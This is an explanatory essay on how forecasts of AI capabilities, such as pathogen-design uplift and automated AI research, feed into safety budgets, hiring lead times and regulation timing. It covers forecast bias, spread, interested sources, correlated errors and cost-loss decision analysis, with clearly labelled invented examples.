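# How forecasts of AI capabilities shape spending, staffing and regulation for AI safety

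## Capability forecasts and the safety decisions that depend on them

A capability forecast is a prediction of when AI systems will be able to do a specific task, such as taking over most of the programming at the company that trains them or helping a biologist design a new pathogen. The most useful forecasts give probabilities over a range of dates. AI companies, funders and governments use them to decide how much to spend on safety, whom to hire and when rules should take effect. They need forecasts because safety measures take months or years to build, and nobody knows when the capabilities those measures guard against will appear.

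In a hypothetical case, the director of a public institute that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities must decide on 1 January 2027 whether to build a team to test how much AI models help with designing pathogens. Recruiting the biologists, getting them security clearances and writing the tests will take 18 months, and the money must come out of this year's budget. The director has a forecast that gives a 10% chance that the capability will exist by 1 July 2028, 50% by 1 July 2029 and 90% by 1 July 2030.

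The director first forms a belief from that forecast, perhaps taking it at face value or discounting it because the same forecaster was too early last time. The director then makes a commitment by advertising posts and signing contracts. The safety measure works eighteen months later, on the readiness date, which is 1 July 2028 if nothing slips. The outcome depends on whether this comes before or after the arrival date, when the capability first exists. If the capability arrives on 1 March 2028, developers have models for four months that the institute cannot test. If it arrives in the middle of 2031, the team has spent three years waiting or doing something else.

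Things can go wrong anywhere along this chain, as meteorologists recognised well before anyone applied the idea to AI. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three meanings of "good": the forecast matches what the forecaster believes, it matches what then happens, or it benefits the people who decide. An accurate forecast doesn't benefit the institute if it arrives a month after the budget closes. The American Meteorological Society's *Weather Water Climate Value Chains* adds that spending on communication may bring more benefit than spending on accuracy. By the same logic, the institute might gain more from cutting its recruitment time by six months than from a sharper forecast. It is unclear whether this holds for AI, because AI forecasters have no equivalent of the daily checks that weather forecasters make against the actual weather.

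### What the forecasts are and who acts on them

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, surveys the main forecasting methods. Language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction, and the researchers checked and revised it. Most of the forecasts it cites concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

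Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. The research group METR, for example, tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how many hours it takes a skilled person. This time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. An expert survey asks AI researchers for dates or probabilities. In a 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms pool many people's estimates and reward accuracy. They need an event that someone can check, which tends to narrow the definition of the target and so make the predicted date earlier. On Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026.

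Models based on computing power estimate when the hardware available for training will match some anchor, such as the capacity of the human brain, or how quickly AI will speed up its own development. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the best known, gave a median date of around 2050, and later analysts who used newer trends in similar models got dates nearer 2030. A scenario describes one course of events in detail, which makes it more useful for testing a plan than for estimating probabilities.

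None of these methods has a track record on AGI itself, and their forecasts change quickly. The AI Futures Project, which publishes a model-based forecast, reported that one of its forecasters had moved a median from late 2029 to mid 2028 within about three months. The median was for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The shift of well over a year equals most of the invented institute's lead time, and it happened in less time than the institute would need to fill its first posts.

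Companies use forecasts to divide staff and computing power between safety and other work, set evaluation budgets and schedule safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as of October 2026, calls it plausible "as soon as early 2027" that the company's systems could fully automate, or greatly speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI. Anthropic expects to have met most of its listed goals by then. The target date for two of them, automated investigation of attacks and close monitoring of its own AI development, is 1 January 2027. The target date for a broad hardening of its security is 1 July 2027, some months after the earliest date in the forecast.

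When funders decide how long a grant should last, they implicitly guess how soon AI capabilities will advance. A three-year training programme for new researchers, for example, is worthwhile only if there is still useful work for them when it ends. Sarma and colleagues advise funders to spend some of their money on improving the forecasting and measurement of capabilities, which would help everyone else make decisions.

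Governments fund testing bodies and decide when rules take effect. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele and colleagues, 2025) calls for a European preparedness report to be finished within six months if possible, because AGI may be near and implementation will need whatever time is left. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) asks security standards bodies to keep pace with the spread of new capabilities, so that requirements are in place before vulnerable systems are widely used.

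Agreeing on a forecast would not make people agree on what to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official and a venture capitalist can accept the same odds and still weigh security against innovation differently.

### Why lead time forces a forecast

Lead time is the time between deciding on a safety measure and having it work. Suppose an institute needs 18 months to hire a team and get it ready to test for a new capability. If it starts hiring only when the capability appears, the team will be ready 18 months too late. To be on time, the institute has to start at least 18 months before the capability arrives, when there is nothing yet to observe. Even if the director declines to forecast, waiting another year is a bet that the capability is at least two and a half years away or that a gap in testing would be tolerable.

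Some measures have a much longer lead time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what it would take to protect AI models against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, a standard called Security Level 5. The first draft concentrates on measures that take a long time, such as secure buildings, hardware and organisational capability. Security features in AI chips take years to develop, so a company has to approach chip makers while the design is still open. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues conclude that work must begin now if AI companies are to have the option of this protection by 2028 or 2029, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 as one reason for concern. IFP, an American think tank, says that if US national security depended on this protection tomorrow, the country would still be years from having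 it.

Lead time is partly a matter of choice, though. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to do the slow work in advance so that they can switch on the full standard within six months of deciding to. A company that had done this work would need to forecast only six months ahead. Danzig (2011), writing about American defence procurement in *Driving in the Dark*, argued more generally that the longer the gap between decision and delivery, the more a programme depends on prediction. One of his examples is the flu vaccine, which takes so long to adapt each season that it is typically mismatched to the need. A Pentagon research programme cut the time needed to produce a million units against a previously unknown virus to 16 weeks, which is fast enough that nobody has to guess the virus beforehand.

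Another option is to hold back the AI until the safeguard is ready. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place", with a delay to deployment or development if they are not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment as one of the elements that company safety policies share. A company that keeps such a promise can finish a safeguard late without releasing a dangerous model. But only the developer can do this, and only for its own models, because neither the institute nor a funder can postpone a training run. The longer the safeguard takes, the longer and more expensive the developer's delay, so a company that expects to keep its promise still has good reason to forecast capabilities.

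*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues that outside testers and government institutes would prepare better if developers told them, before training a model, when it would be finished. It also argues that governments could use this notice to ready police, cybersecurity teams or schools. Such notice helps an existing team plan its schedule, but it probably comes too late for an institute that has no team.

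### Early or late, biased or uncertain

The terms "early-biased" and "late-biased" describe these forecasts more clearly than "optimistic" and "pessimistic". A forecast is early-biased if it predicts a capability sooner than it arrives, and late-biased if it predicts it later. Sarma and colleagues use "optimistic" to mean early when they write that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent. That word suits an engineer who expects to finish a safeguard early, because that would be good news, but not a safety planner who expects a dangerous capability next year.

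A forecast biased toward early dates leads the institute to pay for a team before there is anything for it to find, while one biased toward late dates leaves a period when the capability exists but the team does not. Those who would plan for early dates argue that being caught unprepared does far more harm than spending money too soon on hiring testers and developing tests, especially since both keep some of their value. Critics respond that this reasoning can justify almost any level of spending, and that premature rules do unmeasurable damage, such as preventing research. Which error is worse depends on the safety measure being considered.

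Bias concerns where the whole forecast sits on the calendar; spread concerns how wide it is. The institute's forecast is fairly narrow, with 80% of its probability between July 2028 and July 2030. A wider forecast could have the same midpoint. Or the narrow forecast could be early-biased by a year, in which case the right odds are the same ones moved a year later. In invented numbers, the chance that the capability arrives before the team is ready would be:

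| Odds that apply | Start January 2027, ready July 2028 | Start January 2028, ready July 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | 10% | 50% |
| Wide forecast, same midpoint | 30% | 50% |
| Narrow forecast, moved a year later | 1% | 10% |

A director who knows about the bias can simply start a year later and face the same 10% risk as before, but cannot correct for a wide spread this way. Under the wide forecast, the risk of being late is three times as high even for a team that starts at once, and a director who has read only the headline "mid 2029" cannot tell the two forecasts apart. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists taking the point estimate and ignoring the error bars as a common mistake.

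The date a capability arrives is seldom enough to show what was wrong with a forecast. If the capability arrives in June 2028, the narrow forecast may have been biased late, or an event with roughly a one-in-ten chance may have happened. Even the best forecaster will be somewhat uncertain about the date because, as Danzig argues, it is harder to predict when something will happen than what will happen. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades before 1914, yet bond prices barely fell in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

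Forecasts can also affect when a capability arrives. A forecast that it will arrive early may attract money and researchers and so speed up its development, while a forecast that it will arrive late may do the reverse. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that chip makers felt they had to keep. They do not estimate how strong the effect is in AI, but a forecast that turns out to be accurate may be so partly because it influenced development.

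### Which date the decision needs

A sound forecast can still mislead someone who needed a forecast of a different event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; companies put it into widely used products; and it begins to change productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. The gaps between these events can range from months to decades. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

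In the expert survey with the 2047 median, the same researchers gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires adoption as well as ability. Part of the gap comes from how the questions were worded, but a planner who used the wrong figure would be off by 69 years.

Security against theft has to be timed to when a model first exists, because a spy can steal a model that has no customers. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to produce more and more of their value by doing research inside the company, so anyone who waits for a product launch may act too late. The pathogen team also has to plan around when a model first exists, because it needs access before release. Safeguards against misuse by customers, however, have to work by the day of deployment.

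The institute also has to avoid using an AGI forecast in place of its own. Dangerous abilities in biology or hacking may come well before general intelligence, so an AGI date would be too late for the team's purposes, perhaps by years. The arrival of AGI can also be hard to date. *Broad Timelines* (2026) likens AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to make out from the valley but much vaguer once hikers reach it, and mentions an article in *Nature* arguing that current systems already qualify. A forecast of something testable, such as a score on a fixed set of laboratory problems, is less ambiguous.

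Policies on jobs and training can wait longest, since governments can watch wages and employment and respond to changes. But Sarma and colleagues add that retraining programmes, portable benefits and funding for more generous unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. A labour ministry that plans to respond to the evidence therefore has to start this work before the evidence arrives.

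## Choosing a forecast and estimating its error

The director of the invented institute had one forecast, but a real planner has dozens, most of them about AGI, and has to decide how far to trust each one. The planner first names the capability that the decision depends on, then finds forecasts of it, turns them into probabilities over dates, and widens or shifts those probabilities to allow for the errors in similar past forecasts. This last adjustment is the hardest step, because the record of AI forecasts is short and the errors don't all go in the same direction.

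### Naming the capability

The pathogen team needs a checkable description of the AI capability it is concerned with, such as a model that lets biology graduates solve a fixed set of laboratory planning problems that they fail without it. This description specifies what the ability is, who is being helped and how to tell when it has arrived.

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 expert survey, the median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labour". AI Impacts, which runs the survey, defines the first as AI that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second as the point when machines could be built to do the same for any occupation. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them, so they don't support Sarma and colleagues' explanation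 that the later date reflects economic deployment. Because an occupation is made up of tasks, the date for occupations should come no later than the date for tasks, yet respondents put it 69 years later. A planner should be wary of treating either median as a settled opinion.

It also helps to read the exact question. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecast was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. It corrected its wording after a critic pointed out the error, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. A panellist could feel almost certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23% of colleagues to disagree.

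Forecasts of a specific effect are easier to use. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, a development planners can watch for.

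### From one date to a range

Planners receive many forecasts as a single year, but the institute needs the early part of the range because it wants no more than a 10% risk of being late. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so a planner who saw only the later year would have seen no reason to hurry.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the same survey and recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of the median. Combining the experts' answers about tasks and occupations gives a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These figures are already old. AI Impacts has since surveyed more researchers, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes their answers as "sooner than we thought".

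A planner can draw a curve through two or three points and read off the probability for any date. If the forecast gives only a median, the planner has to take the curve's width from a comparable forecast. The curve is usually skewed toward later dates, because a capability that doesn't exist yet can't arrive before today but can arrive decades after the median.

### How recent forecasts turned out

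Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public expected much too little progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd, a writer on AI, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and made formal forecasts as a LEAP panellist that August.

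For comparison, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different group of 421 people, who forecast the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
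| FrontierMath | Epoch AI's respondents | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | Epoch AI's respondents | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Epoch AI's respondents | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
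| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Epoch AI's respondents | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |

For planning, errors in time matter more than errors in percentage points. Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but they had passed that a year earlier. Todd also expected 97% in 2030, and models came within three points of that more than three years early. In this case, at least, the longer-range forecast was off by more time.

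Todd gives two reasons for the miss. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster one continued. Todd had also misread how test scores grow. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who goes on adding two points a year will fall behind. (The rule fails near the top of the scale, where tests saturate.)

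The mathematics forecasts were off by far more. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

The result most relevant to the institute is about biology. Epoch AI's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. Many had reasoned that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new threat, which was probably right, but they underestimated how much a model could help people with basic training, and meaningful help of that kind could also raise the rating.

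Older results are evidence against moving every AI forecast earlier. An Open Philanthropy analysis of Metaculus forecasts found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publication measures and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 experts had dated 32 milestones, and judged their predictions "just right" after six years. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. These results give a planner more reason to move a forecast earlier when it concerns test scores than when it concerns unemployment.

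The ranking of forecasters may not last either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the short-run questions in a 2022 tournament and found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but neither beat simple algorithms. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Short-run accuracy has so far not shown whose long-run forecasts are right. Extrapolating a trend takes almost no work, so a planner should have a reason to prefer an expert's date to the extrapolated one.

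### A forecast that keeps moving

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, with enough numbers for others to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) graded each numerical prediction by how fast events had moved, as a percentage of the scenario's pace. The overall figure was about 65%. Lifland and Kokotajlo added in July that newer data suggested about 75%, and by August the project's estimate was 70% to 90%.

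The scenario has AI taking over all coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months, until August 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the 65% estimate to mid-2028.

The predictions behind this single figure varied considerably in accuracy. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified in mid 2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. The time horizon of AI systems was on schedule when measured against the curve the project had intended to print, but a third behind when measured against the one it printed by mistake. *AI 2027* tended to predict progress too early, at a time when almost everyone else tended to predict it too late, and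 Todd still counts it among the most accurate forecasts.

The project's own expectations moved about much more. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, shifted from expecting AGI in about 2027 to about 2030. The medians then came back:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
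| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. A superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding milestone, at which the company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so November's revision was larger than it appears in the table.

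Some of these changes came from new measurements and some from judgement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought, about every four months by Kokotajlo's estimate instead of every five and a half. But Kokotajlo had also been impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and now thought that an automated coder needed a time horizon of one year instead of three. That lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by around six months on its own.

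Planners can't rebuild a budget every time these medians move, but they can instead use the end of the forecast range that their decision depends on. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a separate forecast from each author for the automated coder. Their medians were up to 26 months apart, and their 90% dates ran from April 2030 to October 2070, but their 10% dates all fell between January and June 2027. A security team willing to accept a 10% risk of being late could therefore have made nearly the same plan from any of the three forecasts, while a foundation setting up a twenty-year research programme would have had to choose between them.

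Past revisions also give a rough minimum for the error. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved by about two years between January and August 2026, so anyone who planned around the January date should have allowed for an error of at least two years. A revision that large doesn't by itself indicate a bad forecaster. Kokotajlo's 80% range in August was more than three years wide, and a median with that much uncertainty around it will move as evidence comes in.

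The November revision was more worrying. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast mainly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate. They took this to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by that month. They listed possible explanations but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. Until they do, an allocator should treat the model's ranges as too narrow.

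### Sources with something to gain

In May 2025 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the EU's annual budget conference that when the current budget was negotiated, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, and argued that the next budget would have to respond fast.

More than 70 AI scientists asked her to retract the statement and accused her of promoting the companies' "AI hype", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, counted over 200 signatories by mid November. They wrote that she had given no evidence and had echoed the claims of American technology executives, whose interests are "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science". They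 did not identify the statements she had relied on. Her date does match that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Anthropic also told the American government in March 2025 to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027.

A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, but that AI had progressed faster than older forecasts predicted and plans should stay flexible. This is a weaker claim than the one in the speech but a better argument, because a flexible budget makes sense if forecasts have been wrong by decades, whether or not the newest one is right.

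Todd found that company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too early and that superforecasters, who had nothing to sell, did worse. This makes the scientists' objection seem weaker. Todd suggests multiplying the time leaders predict by one to three, so a forecast of "mid 2026" in a speech from May 2025 would become a range from mid 2026 to the summer of 2028. That range is usable, although Todd's rule is based on predictions over much shorter periods.

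However, Todd's result does not prove that the leaders know more. Progress sped up during those 18 months, which favours whoever habitually names the earliest dates, and the same habit would have put them last if progress had stalled. The result also depends on the grading method. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts each prediction as a hit or a miss, and by September dated claims by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman had all missed. Under that method, a claim that comes true nine months late is a miss, while Todd's method treats it as a near success. Todd's method is more informative for a team with an 18-month lead time because it shows how long the delay was. The phrase "approach human reasoning" would be hard to grade by any method, which is a fault in the speech regardless of who inspired it.

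Employees of AI companies also expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In interviews with 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies. Insiders may expect faster progress because they see unreleased models first, because they own shares, or because people who expect fast progress are more likely to take the job. The surveys cannot separate these explanations.

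A planner can use the simple model in the August update from Lifland and colleagues to work out how much the forecast depends on the interested source. The model starts from the current speed-up that AI gives to coding, *u*, assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and puts the arrival of the automated coder at the point where the speed-up reaches 20. The wait in months is then 5 × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)).

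Anthropic's staff put *u* at about 4 in an internal survey. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, but thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo chose 2, which gives a date of May 2028. The staff's figure would give September 2027 and METR's upper figure of 1.2 would give May 2029, a difference of 20 months. There is some reason to discount the staff's figure, because experienced programmers in an earlier randomised trial by METR believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

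Interested parties can also influence benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which the contributing mathematicians learned only when OpenAI announced a model's score. The progress in mathematics is still real, because AI has since solved problems that had no known solutions to leak. A planner who relies on a biology benchmark may not be able to confirm progress in this way. Advocates of caution deserve the same scrutiny as companies. For example, the November update that predicts superhuman researchers in 2027 also calls for a pause in AI development.

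### Errors that forecasters share

Averaging many forecasts cancels errors only where the errors differ. If each forecast is typically wrong by *s* years and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* forecasts is typically wrong by *s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). For example, if ten forecasts are each typically wrong by two years, their average is typically wrong by about eight months if their errors are independent, but by about 19 months if the correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, the average of ten forecasts is only about as accurate as one and a half independent forecasts would be, and adding another hundred would hardly improve it.

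Nobody has measured *r* for AI forecasts, but it is unlikely to be small. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and companies share social networks and incentives. The AI Futures Project says that Kokotajlo partly defers to Eli Lifland, a co-author, and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, when estimating how quickly the coding speed-up doubles. It also says that it gave some weight in its April update to company researchers who said that automated AI research was coming soon. A planner who averages the project's forecast with the companies' own statements therefore counts some opinions twice.

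The revisions of November 2026 show the same problem on a larger scale. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the reactions to METR's report. The AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, were among those rethinking their dates, though there were also many sceptics. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, everyone who changed their dates because of its report will be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement adds little evidence to the original estimate.

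Agreement between methods is stronger evidence than agreement between people who have read the same report. In August the AI Futures Project estimated when the automated coder would arrive, using time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue separately, and got similar answers. Revenue figures come from company accounts, which are a very different kind of evidence from laboratory tests. But the same three people chose the settings for each estimate, so the three results are not fully independent.

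Sarma and colleagues rate the signals that planners commonly use by how consistent and independent they are, not by how well they predict a date. They give a high rating to trends in computing power, capital investment and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. The continued improvement of models with more data and computing power gets a medium rating, and forecasts of a specific year or of economic impact get a low one. The general movement of forecasts therefore deserves more trust than any specific year.

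The high rating for the movement of forecasts seems generous, given how much the forecasters read each other's work. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that investment has a similar weakness. The companies that spend most on AI are often the ones that predict the earliest dates, and some may be spending out of fear of a rival rather than a belief about timing.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

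A forecast of early arrival can help make itself true by attracting money and talent, and it can also coordinate the people who read it. After the chip industry's association based its planning roadmaps on Moore's law, companies, investors and governments all prepared for the same pace. Sarma and colleagues think a shared timeline could be useful in AI too, since safety researchers and regulators could prepare together.

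A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and publishes them partly to persuade people to slow down. If it succeeds, the superhuman researcher won't arrive in 2027, and the forecast will look wrong even though it only described what would happen without a slowdown.

A planner who uses a conditional forecast has to adjust it for the chance that its condition won't hold. In a hypothetical case, a forecast gives a 60% chance of a capability by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and the planner sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that date out. The planner should then plan for a 45% chance (0.75 × 60%). Most planners can treat the date as outside their control, but a government considering a pause needs a separate forecast for each option because its own decision affects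 the date.

### Correcting the institute's forecast

The director's forecast gave the pathogen capability a 10% chance of arriving by July 2028, when the team would be ready, 50% by July 2029 and 90% by July 2030. Suppose the same forecaster has made ten earlier forecasts of biological capabilities that have since arrived. (All the numbers here are invented.) Each forecast had an 80% range, but only five of the capabilities arrived within their ranges. On average, the capabilities arrived four months before the forecaster's median date.

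If 80% ranges catch only half of the outcomes, they are 50% ranges. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, the director has to make the range 1.9 times as wide to catch 80% of outcomes, extending it from 12 months either side of the median to almost 23. The wider range raises the estimated chance that the capability arrives before the team is ready from 10% to 25%. Also moving the median four months earlier, to March 2029, raises that chance to 33%.

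The evidence for widening the range is stronger than the evidence for shifting it. If the forecaster's 80% ranges were well calibrated, five or fewer of ten outcomes would fall inside them only about 3% of the time. The average miss of four months could easily be chance, because with errors this large the average of ten is uncertain by nearly six months. The list also omits capabilities that the forecaster expected by now but that have not arrived, and leaving out these early forecasts exaggerates the forecaster's bias toward late dates. The director might reasonably widen the range by the full amount but shift it by only a month or two until someone has added the missing cases.

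With the full correction, the curve also gives a 7% chance that the capability arrived before January 2027, when the director is deciding. If tests on current models ruled this out, the chance of being late would fall from 33% to about 27%. The institute has no team to run those tests, so the director has to plan with 33% unless another laboratory can run them.

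## Calculating what a forecast costs when it is too early or too late

Whether the institute can accept a 33% chance of being late depends on how much harm lateness would do and how much it would cost to avoid. Decision analysis has one method for deciding whether to take a precaution and another for deciding when it should be ready. Both need numbers for harms that nobody has measured, so the costs in the worked examples are invented.

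### Whether to act

Suppose an outside laboratory offers, for $6 million, to test new AI models until the institute's own team is ready in July 2028. If the pathogen capability arrives during that time and nobody is testing for it, it will cause $60 million of harm that testing would have averted. The director's estimates of the chance that it arrives in that period ranged from 27% to 33%, so we assume the true probability is 30%.

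Hiring the laboratory costs $6 million whether or not the capability arrives. Declining costs $60 million if it arrives and nothing if it doesn't, which averages $18 million at a 30% chance, so the director should hire the laboratory. In general, if a precaution costs *C*, the avoidable loss is *L* and the probability of that loss is *p*, going without the precaution costs *p* × *L* on average. The precaution is worth taking when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*, which is 10% here.

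Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972) cites a formal derivation by Thompson and Brier from 1955. Ångström had already characterised users of forecasts by the ratio of these two costs in papers from 1919 and 1922, according to *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* (Liljas and Murphy, 1994).

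The model gives a price for a wrong forecast:

| True probability | Forecast | Director's decision | Expected cost | Cost of the best decision | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | Decline | $18 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| 30% | 60% | Hire | $6 million | $6 million | Nothing |
| 4% | 15% | Hire | $6 million | $2.4 million | $3.6 million |
| 4% | 1% | Decline | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | Nothing |

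The 60% forecast is further from the truth than the 5% forecast but does no damage, because bias matters only when it changes the decision. Even a bias that changes the decision can cost little. If the true probability is 11% and the forecast is 9%, the director wrongly declines to hire the laboratory, but the mistake costs only $0.6 million. Wrongly declining can cost up to $54 million, if the capability is certain to arrive, whereas wrongly hiring wastes at most $6 million, if it has no chance of arriving.

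The director can correct a known bias in probabilities just as in dates, for instance by treating a forecast of 5% as 30%. Richardson notes in *Predictability and economic value* that such relabelling usually works.

A threshold as low as 10% is ordinary in weather decisions. Richardson lists ratios of cost to loss from studies of real users: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should send out its lorries even when seven trips in eight turn out to be unnecessary. It can work out its ratio from years of accidents and salt bills, but a planner guarding against a capability that has never existed has to guess the ratio.

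Yes-or-no forecasts are a poor guide for planners with low thresholds. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, points out that forecasters who name only the likelier outcome assume every user has a cost-loss ratio of 0.5. Richardson found that yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead were useless to anyone with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6, while probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users. The statement "AGI will not arrive before 2030" has the same defect. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by then could make it in good faith, and a planner with a 10% threshold would wrongly decide not to prepare.

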